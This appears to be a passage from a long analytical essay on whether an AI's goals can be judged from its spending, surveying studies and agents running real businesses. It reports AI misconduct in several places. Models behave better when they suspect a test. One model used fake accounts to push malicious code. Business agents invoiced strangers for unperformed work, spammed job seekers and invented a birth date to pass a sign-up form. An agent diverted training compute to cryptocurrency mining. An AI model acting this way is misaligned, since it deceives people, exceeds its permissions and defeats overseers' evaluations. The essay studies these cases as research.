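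People might be able to judge an AI's goals while it still needs some people's approval, because it may stop needing others' support earlier. Those others might live in a region with no industry or political influence, for example. How the AI treats them is better evidence of its goals than how it treats voters in the capital, provided it doesn't expect the voters to find out or care.

### Models that notice tests

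Another approach is to test the AI beforehand in a situation where it seems to have nothing to gain from approval. This works only if the AI doesn't realise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as it should) in 96% of cases. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

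A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. To check whether this awareness affected behavior, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal workings during audits and a judge score the results. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company said little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

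*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have worked partly by hinting that shortcuts were unwelcome. Still, anyone who had seen only the runs with the line would have estimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating at about a fifth of its rate without the line.

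Experts can disagree about what good behaviour shows even when they can examine the models directly. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

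But an AI that suspects a test may still behave badly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment, because an AI that wants approval has a reason to behave well whatever its other goals are.

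None of these tests asked a model to divide output between people and growth, so they don't show that an indifferent AI would spend generously to win approval. A caring AI might notice a test just as easily. But the results do suggest that an indifferent AI might know when to imitate a caring one. If an AI treated the inhabitants of a small trial economy well, researchers would have to ask how likely it was that the AI had recognised the trial. In a real economy with published accounts, the AI would already know that people were judging its spending.

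### Commitments that an indifferent AI would avoid

While people still have some power over the AI, they could ask it for a commitment that would hold after they lost that power. Kreps and Sobel use the example of a used-car seller who offers to pay for repairs for a few months. The offer is cheap if the car is good and expensive if it is bad, so a buyer can treat it as evidence of the car's quality. To be equally informative, an AI's commitment would have to be irreversible and require a sacrifice that is smaller for a caring AI than for an indifferent one.

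An AI can't prove that it cares about people just by making a sacrifice. If it destroyed 50 units of its own output to prove its sincerity, a caring AI would lose at least as much as an indifferent one, so people would learn only how badly it wanted their approval.

A yearly grant is reversible because the AI can stop paying it. A law guaranteeing the grant doesn't change this if the AI controls the courts and the police. Farms and power plants that people could run and defend without the AI's help would be much harder to take back. Thompson points out that even an indifferent AI might commit to limits on itself, such as a cap on its share of what people produce, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of it. Such a commitment is weak evidence that the AI cares about people as long as it needs their work.

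Whether people get a fixed amount or a share of output also matters. An indifferent AI might give them a fixed 10 units a year in return for approval, because that would delay its expansion by only 55 days. Giving them a permanent 10% of net output would cut its growth from 70% a year to 63%, and after ten years it would have half the capital it would have had if it gave them nothing. A caring AI would lose much less by its own standards, because it wants people to benefit and they could reinvest whatever they didn't need.

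A caring AI might still refuse, for instance if it expected people to use their share to fight one another. And an indifferent AI might accept even the 10% if the alternative was being shut down. Its acceptance then wouldn't show that it cared about people, though they would still have a tenth of the economy.

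## Experiments in which AI models divide a budget

Researchers can give a language model a small budget, change the prices and record what it buys. Chen and colleagues did this in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run, the model made 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs with each pair, for a total of 10,000 decisions. In a parallel experiment, they gave the tasks to 347 Americans.

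GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than the people did. According to Andrews, its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in every domain, or roughly like wasting less than 0.3% of its budget. But its consistency fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices differently, for example by saying that a unit cost two points instead of saying that a point bought half a unit. It also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 ready-made bundles.

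A high score is also easier to get than it sounds. A program that always put 3 points into one good and 97 into the other would score a perfect 1, because an agent with an elasticity of substitution of 1 also spends fixed shares of its budget on each good. Andrews adds that tests with only two goods and a limited number of budgets may miss inconsistencies that tests with more goods and budgets would find.

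### Consistency in later models

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) gave 39 models a harder test. It used five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to restrict people's freedom for the general good. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of answers, all limited by a constraint that worked like a budget. Agreeing more on one question changed how far the model could agree on the others, by an amount that varied from round to round.

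Seror then compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same sets. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and two of those beat 99%. About two models would pass the 95% mark by chance, so some of the seven probably had fairly stable preferences. Thirty models failed to beat even 90% of the random choosers, though some may have failed because the 100 options left out the answer they would have chosen. One of the seven that passed was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so passing doesn't seem to require much sophistication.

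AI models appear more consistent in simpler tests. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten Llama models. It found substantial evidence of circular preferences in only 11 instances, all in versions that Meta had trained further for conversation.

In the best-known work in this area, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, which could be as different as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers. More capable models had more coherent preferences. Models also had some preferences that no developer would have wanted, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above those of others.

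If the trend continues, an AI capable of running an economy will probably act on something close to a stable objective. Estimating that objective from its spending would then be more worthwhile, but passing a consistency test would be less informative, since a caring AI and an indifferent one would probably both pass.

### How the options are presented

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The study assumes that a model values a portfolio at

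V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β measures how much the model dislikes risk. All 12 models turned out to be risk averse, with values of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114. The difference matters in practice. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. At the lowest β the safer portfolio is worth 4.6 and the riskier one 6.9, so the model should take the risk. At the highest, they are worth 3.6 and −1.4, and it shouldn't. Someone who delegates an investment decision without mentioning risk will get a different portfolio depending on whose model they use.

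The models never preferred a portfolio that was worse on both counts, and they rarely chose in cycles. They did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical portfolios, several models strongly favoured one letter over the other. Buchanan and Foster point out that this was harmless because the money went to the same place either way. A more serious problem was that adding a third portfolio, plainly worse than one already on offer, often shifted the odds of choosing between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no such shift, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Their rankings mostly stayed the same, but the strength of their preferences changed, which could change a decision when two options are nearly equal.

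Descriptions can also change what models buy. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate of premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. An auditor who had only the prices and purchases would see a preference that changed for no apparent reason, so auditors may also need to know how the AI's instructions described each budget.

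### Money for the model or for someone else

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. It is the closest laboratory equivalent to the split in the example ledger, and researchers have run it with many models. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15, and reasoning models gave more after the experimenters induced sadness in them. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that directly described the model as a generous or an egoistic decision maker. If a sentence of context can change how much a model gives, the amount it gives in one setting is weak evidence of how much it would give in another.

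Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this directly on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They assumed that a model judges an outcome by

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's, E is an effect on the environment, and *m*, *q* and *v* are the weights on money, inequality and the environment. (They also divide the total by a constant.) The number *a* is altruism. At 0 the model counts only its own money, at 0.5 it counts both players' equally, and at 1 it counts only its partner's.

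They estimated these numbers twice. One set of estimates came from 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly taken from economics and psychology, in which the model picked from a menu of allocations. The other came from three games of up to five rounds, in which the model received 10 tokens a round and played against a partner whose rule it was given. All three models weighted the two players' money about equally in the one-off choices, but their altruism was close to zero in every game. They also put much less weight on the environment in the games.

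Suppose, for example, that two players share a common pot, and each token contributed to it pays 0.6 tokens to each player. A model that contributes a token loses 0.4 tokens, and its partner gains 0.6. When *a* is 0.5, the weighted sum of the loss and the gain is +0.1, so the model should contribute. When *a* is 0, the sum is −0.4, so it should keep the token. The same model would therefore look generous or selfish depending on which of the two tests an observer had seen.

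Bad planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted. Perhaps the models treat a list of allocations as a test of generosity and a game as something to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so their results can't show whether that is the reason.

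Partners did well in two of the three games anyway. In one, both players risked a loss if they contributed too little, so a model that cared only about its own tokens had reason to contribute. In the other, taking too much from a shared resource lowered everyone's returns. An observer who saw only what the partners received could have mistaken self-interest for kindness. Residents could make the same mistake about an AI that fed them because it needed their work.

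None of this money was real, and the models could not have spent it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing real sacrifice in *AI Revealed Preferences* by making 20 models do the work they chose. In one experiment, models chose whether to do a task a set number of times or twice that number. For outputs of the same length, they chose the smaller number more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

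In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Some were questions people had asked on Quora. Others, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, were reconstructed from essays that models had written when told to write whatever they liked. The models almost always preferred the leisure questions to the Quora questions. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

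Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers train models to do, since customers would like an AI that doesn't mind tedious work. If that is right, an AI in charge of an economy might have tastes that nobody intended or thought to look for. Still, it is unclear what a model loses by writing another 80 Roman numerals. The researchers measure effort by the amount of text produced, and admit that they have no better measure. The experiment shows which work models choose, but not how much human welfare they would give up to get it.

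### What models say they want

Asking an AI about its goals would be simpler than inferring them from its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) compared what four models said about their goals with the decisions they made about patients. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked each model for the probability that the patient was ill, because its decision would depend on that belief as well as on its preferences.

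If we ignore deferral, a model that says missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the model starts diagnosing only at 25%, its choices imply that a missed illness is three times as bad. Yamin and colleagues found that models often exaggerated in this way. The table shows how many of each model's decisions matched the weights it reported for the outcomes, and how many matched the weights inferred from its choices.

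| Model | Match with reported costs | Match with inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, a 24% match is worse than guessing among three possible actions. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general hardly helped.

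Telling the models which costs to use worked only partly. The preferences implied by GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in an eighth of settings with high reasoning and a quarter with minimal reasoning. Giving the models the true probability of illness also changed their apparent preferences, making them act as if deferring had become more costly. So beliefs and preferences were not as separate as the method assumes. An auditor would have the same difficulty separating the beliefs and preferences of an AI that spent little on clinics.

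Seror also found that models' constrained choices implied more support for restricting people's freedom, using personal data without consent and letting machines make moral decisions than the models seemed to express when they could answer the moral questions freely. This difference might particularly interest people who wonder whether an AI would override them for the general good.

But the size of such gaps depends partly on how researchers measure them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined what happens when models may decline to choose. When models could give neutral answers to abstract questions about values, their stated values matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better, because this removed weak preferences from the comparison. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many models consistently said that it depended or that they had no preference, and the correlation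 between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below. An AI with a budget has less room for such answers, since any output it refuses to allocate still ends up somewhere, such as in storage.

Many studies also call a choice "revealed" when it has no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model might say whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and then decide what to do when a trolley is about to hit five people. They object that the trolley scenario is as hypothetical as the principle, so the study compares two kinds of statement.

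### Preferences that don't change behaviour

Even a consistent set of choices may not affect what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The utility functions they fitted predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94%.

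The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If the models wanted the outcomes they had chosen, they should have written better when a favoured outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when they were directly urged to try hard. Their work got worse when the prize was something generally considered harmful.

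Other studies have found links between models' preferences and their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations matched their preferences, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence and advice may be easier to influence than essay quality. Whatever the reason, a utility function fitted to one kind of choice can fail completely to predict another kind of behaviour, so a questionnaire about human welfare is a poor substitute for watching an AI allocate resources.

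### Goals that researchers planted

All these studies estimate a model's goals without a known answer to check against. To find out how accurate such estimates are, researchers have to give a model a goal and see whether others can identify it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which four teams tried to discover a model's objective without being told what it was. The researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective, using the model's internal workings and training data as well as conversations with it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

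One team's failure on one model is weak evidence that behaviour isn't enough to identify an AI's goals. But that team could ask the model anything, which is much more than someone reading national accounts can do. The result suggests that an auditor should press for training records and access to the model's internals before finding out whether the accounts are informative.

The planted goal in that game had nothing to do with dividing resources. Buchanan and Foster came closer to planting one that does. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which had a β of about 0.009, and trained one copy to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the odds that an agent with the target β would choose one over the other, and adjusted the copy until its odds were similar. They then estimated each copy's β from its choices between pairs it had not seen in training.

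| Planted β | Recovered β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates are off by 13% and just over 1%. The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they don't, since each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. The errors are still small, and the two copies are easy to tell apart.

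This is the best evidence so far that choices about money can reveal a known objective, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The researchers knew the exact form of the utility function and had to estimate only one number, apart from a scale factor. They could read the model's internal scores for each answer, so they didn't have to infer its preferences from a limited number of decisions. They had also trained the preference into the model using the same kind of choice that they later used to recover it. The model had no other aim that would give it a reason to hide the preference.

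Abels and colleagues tried to recover a wider range of goals, though these were instructions in the prompt rather than hidden objectives. They gave the models 23 combinations of priorities in ordinary language and compared each with the weights they inferred. The correlation was 0.83 for the one-off choices and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the three games.

Extreme priorities were easy to recognise. Models told to care only about themselves had an average estimated altruism of 0.05 in the games, and models told to care only about their partner had 0.93. Intermediate priorities were harder to recognise. The average estimate in the games was 0.47 when the instructions gave money a third of the total weight and 0.48 when they gave it half. Models told to care only about the environment appeared to give it a weight of 0.42 in the shared-resource game and 0.99 in the game about avoiding a collective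 loss. The method might therefore distinguish an AI that cared only about people from one that didn't care about them at all, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether an AI gave people a third or a half of the weight in its objective. The results also cannot show how much of the error came from the estimates and how much from models that didn't follow their instructions exactly.

More encouragingly, they found that estimates from one game predicted choices in another about as well as knowing the model's instructions did, and often better. So behaviour in one setting can help even an observer who hasn't been told the goal predict behaviour in a related one.

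### An experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have planted a goal in a model, put the model in charge of a simulated economy and asked outsiders to identify the goal from the accounts. Researchers could do this now with open-weight models.

Researchers could start with copies of a single model. They would give half the copies human welfare as a final goal, and the other half something unrelated, such as the number of paperclips that exist at the end. A planner that is content to wait can reinvest heavily whatever its goal, so each half would need both patient and impatient copies. Within each of these four groups, half the copies would also believe that people could shut them down if dissatisfied. That makes eight kinds of AI, and ten copies of each would make 80.

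The results would depend heavily on how the researchers planted the goals. If they trained a model on thousands of budgets that gave people 3%, auditors would find a habit of giving people 3% and learn nothing about what the model would do when that habit no longer served its goal. It would be better to teach the goal without showing the model any budgets, for instance with documents that describe the goal, and then check that the model pursues it in unrelated tasks.

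Each copy would run its economy for several decades, during which a crop would fail, a medicine would become cheap, growth would slow, and people would lose the power to shut the AI down. Auditors would see only the yearly totals spent on people and on new capacity, and would judge whether each copy cared about people. If they guessed, they would get about 40 of the 80 right on average, and 49 or more only about 3% of the time. The researchers could then add access in steps, first showing the auditors what the spending on people bought, then letting them change prices, and finally giving them the training data and the model's internals. The improvement at each step would show how much that kind of access helps.

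The experiment would also replace some of the invented numbers in arguments about AI spending with measured ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 indifferent copies put at least 97% of early output into new capacity, and 24 of the 40 caring copies did the same. Spending of this kind would then favour indifference by a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that an AI was caring should lower that to about 17% after seeing it spend this way. Strictly, the ratio would apply only to goals planted as they were in the experiment, because a goal that a model acquires by accident during training might be vaguer or mixed up with dozens of others.

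### From a hundred points to an economy

The dictator game leaves out growth, the most important feature of the example ledger. Any point the model keeps is lost to the other player, so keeping 97 points of 100 is selfish in a way that reinvesting 97 units need not be. The longest games in these studies last five rounds, so they also provide little evidence about patience over decades.

Another problem is that a model that gives away half of $10 might be giving either a fixed fraction or a fixed amount. Researchers can tell which only by testing budgets that differ by much more than $5 and $15 do. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) has models divide 100 points with a partner who starts with none, which makes the results easy to compare with human experiments but has the same limitation.

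Some experiments come closer to running an economy. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model alone assigns a long series of tasks to recipients with different abilities, trading efficiency against fairness in 63 practical cases. This tests how an AI would divide resources among people, but not how much it would give them in total, because the model has no option to spend on its own goals.

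The price changes are easier to carry over to a real economy. In one version of the game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism*, the other player receives only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. This makes giving four times as expensive, and a price change of this kind is needed to separate a utility weight from an elasticity of substitution. In a real economy, the change would have to be too large for the AI to treat as trivial.

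The successful recoveries also depended on a complete list of what the model might want. Abels and colleagues had one because their instructions mentioned only money, equality and the environment, and their utility function had a term for each. If they had left out the environment term, they would have attributed some of the models' environmental choices to concern for a partner or to error. Someone estimating the goals of an AI-run economy from its spending on people and on capacity would not know whether their list was complete, because the AI might want something that has no line in the accounts.

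## AI agents that already spend money and computing power

Some AI agents already have bank accounts, suppliers and customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. The sums are tiny and people still own everything, but the agents spend real money and can buy things that no researcher thought to list as an option.

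### What the shops earned

The best-documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which began with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad in the company's San Francisco office. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's post *Project Vend*, were to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

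Claudius lost money, and Anthropic reports that the steepest drop came when it bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. With newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks became rare. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement, reports that leading models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

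In April 2026 the company moved on to businesses with rent and staff. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received $21,000 to run a café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona was told to make the café profitable, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. In roughly its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. Both businesses were still losing money in September, according to technews.

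In the newest test, three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. The sales and losses below come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue comes from Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
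| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. But apart from the real vending machines, the real businesses have had no surplus to divide between people and growth. Their accounts can still help show why an agent makes each purchase.

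### Mistakes, persuasion and instructions

An agent's decisions about a single product can have several causes. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius for a tungsten cube as a joke and others made similar requests, so stocking metal cubes fitted the instruction to sell popular products. Claudius lost money on them because it made the mistake of quoting prices without doing any research. It also gave a cube away during a period when customers were talking it into discounts. The shop's accounts would show only the loss on cubes, not these causes.

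In Stockholm, most of the odd purchases seem to have been mistakes. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets it. Someone who saw only the invoices might have suspected hoarding. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because the fresh ones kept spoiling.

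Luna's stock is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) mentions several books about AI, including Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. People visit the shop because an AI runs it, so books about AI are a sensible thing to sell there and don't necessarily show that Luna cares about the future of AI. That explanation would be more plausible if Luna tracked its stock properly and still kept reordering the books when nobody bought them.

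Customers can also change an agent's spending by arguing with it. One pointed out to Claudius that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The people who benefited were those who pushed hardest, though in the accounts this would look like generosity. An economy run this way might do very little for people who couldn't argue with the AI.

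Anthropic tried to stop the giveaways by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, neither of which brought in any money. Anyone tracking only discounts would have overestimated how much stricter the business had become, because some of the generosity had moved to refunds and credits. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

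### Whose goal the accounts show

An agent that has been told to make a profit would probably put its takings into more stock whether it was caring or indifferent, because its instructions require it. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the accounts are better evidence of the instructions than of the agent's character. They may not even show what the owner wants. Andon Labs' founders told Luna to turn a profit, but they run the shop to see what an AI does with it. SFist reports that they don't expect it to be lucrative.

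Owners also influence spending in ways the accounts don't show. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Andon Labs staff still approve Luna's significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Fortune reports that the company has also built in protections for the people its agents employ. Decent treatment of the shop's staff is therefore weak evidence that Luna cares about them.

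*On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the shop agent Luna, explains that a real business teaches Luna things that "pure computation can't", such as how to deal with vendors who stop replying. Learning isn't the aim in Luna's instructions. But the post might just be good publicity, and models' statements about their goals often don't match their choices, as Yamin and colleagues found with medical decisions. If Luna gave up profit to learn something, that would be better evidence that it values learning.

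Giving several models the same instructions is more informative, because the instructions then can't explain differences in how the models behave. In the 77-hour test, Claude advertised heavily and made nearly all the sales. GPT spent just $65 advertising each of its businesses, wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and took a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned customers away. Gemini twice made up a birth date to get through a sign-up form, which Claude refused to do. These differences are some evidence about the models' caution and honesty, although five businesses each over three days is a small sample. GPT's low spending is harder to interpret. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, and if so, it was following its instructions very closely.

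An agent's methods can also be revealing when someone else has chosen its goal. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time. One, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, though the researchers voided the invoices. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them.

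The instruction explains why the agents wanted money, but it didn't tell them to cheat anyone. Their willingness to cheat suggests they gave little weight to the interests of the people they contacted, at least under an instruction that mentioned only money. Sending an invoice costs almost nothing, so someone who examined only the agents' spending would have missed the most worrying thing they did.

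### Spending against instructions

An agent's spending is stronger evidence of its goals when the agent deliberately disobeys its instructions. Suppose people order an AI to give them 3 units and it deliberately gives them 6. If 10% of AIs that care about people would do this and only 1% of indifferent ones would, the extra spending favours the hypothesis that the AI cares by 10 to 1. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that it cares should raise that to about 71%.

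Suppose that another 5% of AIs of either kind would overspend by mistake. The ratio then falls to 15% against 6%, or 2.5, and the observer should raise their estimate only to 38%. If a further 20% of either kind would overspend because someone persuaded them to, the ratio falls to about 1.35 and the estimate to 25%. These percentages are invented, but judging by the shops, mistakes and persuasion seem common in present-day agents. As agents become more reliable, they should depart from instructions less often, and each departure should be stronger evidence about their goals.

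Claudius's discounts worked against the profit it had been told to make. Anthropic suspects that they came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the discounts are evidence of a tendency that wasn't in its instructions. But better prompts helped reduce them, which suggests they were a habit rather than a goal Claudius would have defended.

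Agents have also used resources for things nobody requested. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had chatted all night, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence". This used computing power and did nothing for the shop. Other Claude models had drifted towards spiritual subjects before, so the chats may reflect a shared tendency. It is less clear that the agents wanted anything from them, and more aggressive prompting eventually fixed the problem. On another occasion, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by trying to hire the person who reported it, at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down when a colleague pointed this out.

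*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a more serious case that arose while the team was training ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. A firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like attempts to reach internal systems and to mine cryptocurrency, which means using processors to earn digital money. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across different training runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The team concluded that ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining, though none of its prompts had asked for either.

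The team regards this as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. Mining would have helped ROME only if it could use the proceeds, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have raised its score on a programming task. This makes the mining a doubtful example of instrumental convergence, even though money and computing power are useful for most goals.

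ROME might instead have been imitating people who mine with spare processors, or have installed software that contained a mining program without choosing to mine. The match in timing makes an unrelated intruder less likely, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It would help to know whose account the money was going to, and whether ROME mined more often when it could gain from doing so. The team discovered the mining through network and security records. A bill for the servers might have looked much the same whether the servers were training a model or mining.

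### How much of the spending owners can see

Computing power can be an agent's largest expense, and accounts of its purchases may leave it out. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment spent about $360 on transactions, while running the models cost about $2,800, or almost 90% of the total. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent told to grow an app business. Its balance fell from $350 to $250.50 in a day, but the researchers put the loss at $447. Most of the difference was presumably the cost of running the model. The losses in the 77-hour test exclude the cost of computing, which Faisal notes Andon Labs didn't publish.

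Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days Mona's tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge for AI) cost at least as much as the café takes in. The café usually has fewer than ten purchases a day, and a model that has to think about suppliers and staff uses tokens however few people come in, so this spending doesn't mean that Mona wants computing power for its own sake.

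*AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies, including Uber, Microsoft and Priceline, were also scrambling to deal with these bills by June, and that the Linux Foundation was setting up a body to bring discipline to AI spending. If the two figures in the title cover the same companies and period, those companies were using about 150 times as many tokens as before. The bills wouldn't show how much of that increase came from work that people had asked for.

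## Governments and companies judged by their budgets

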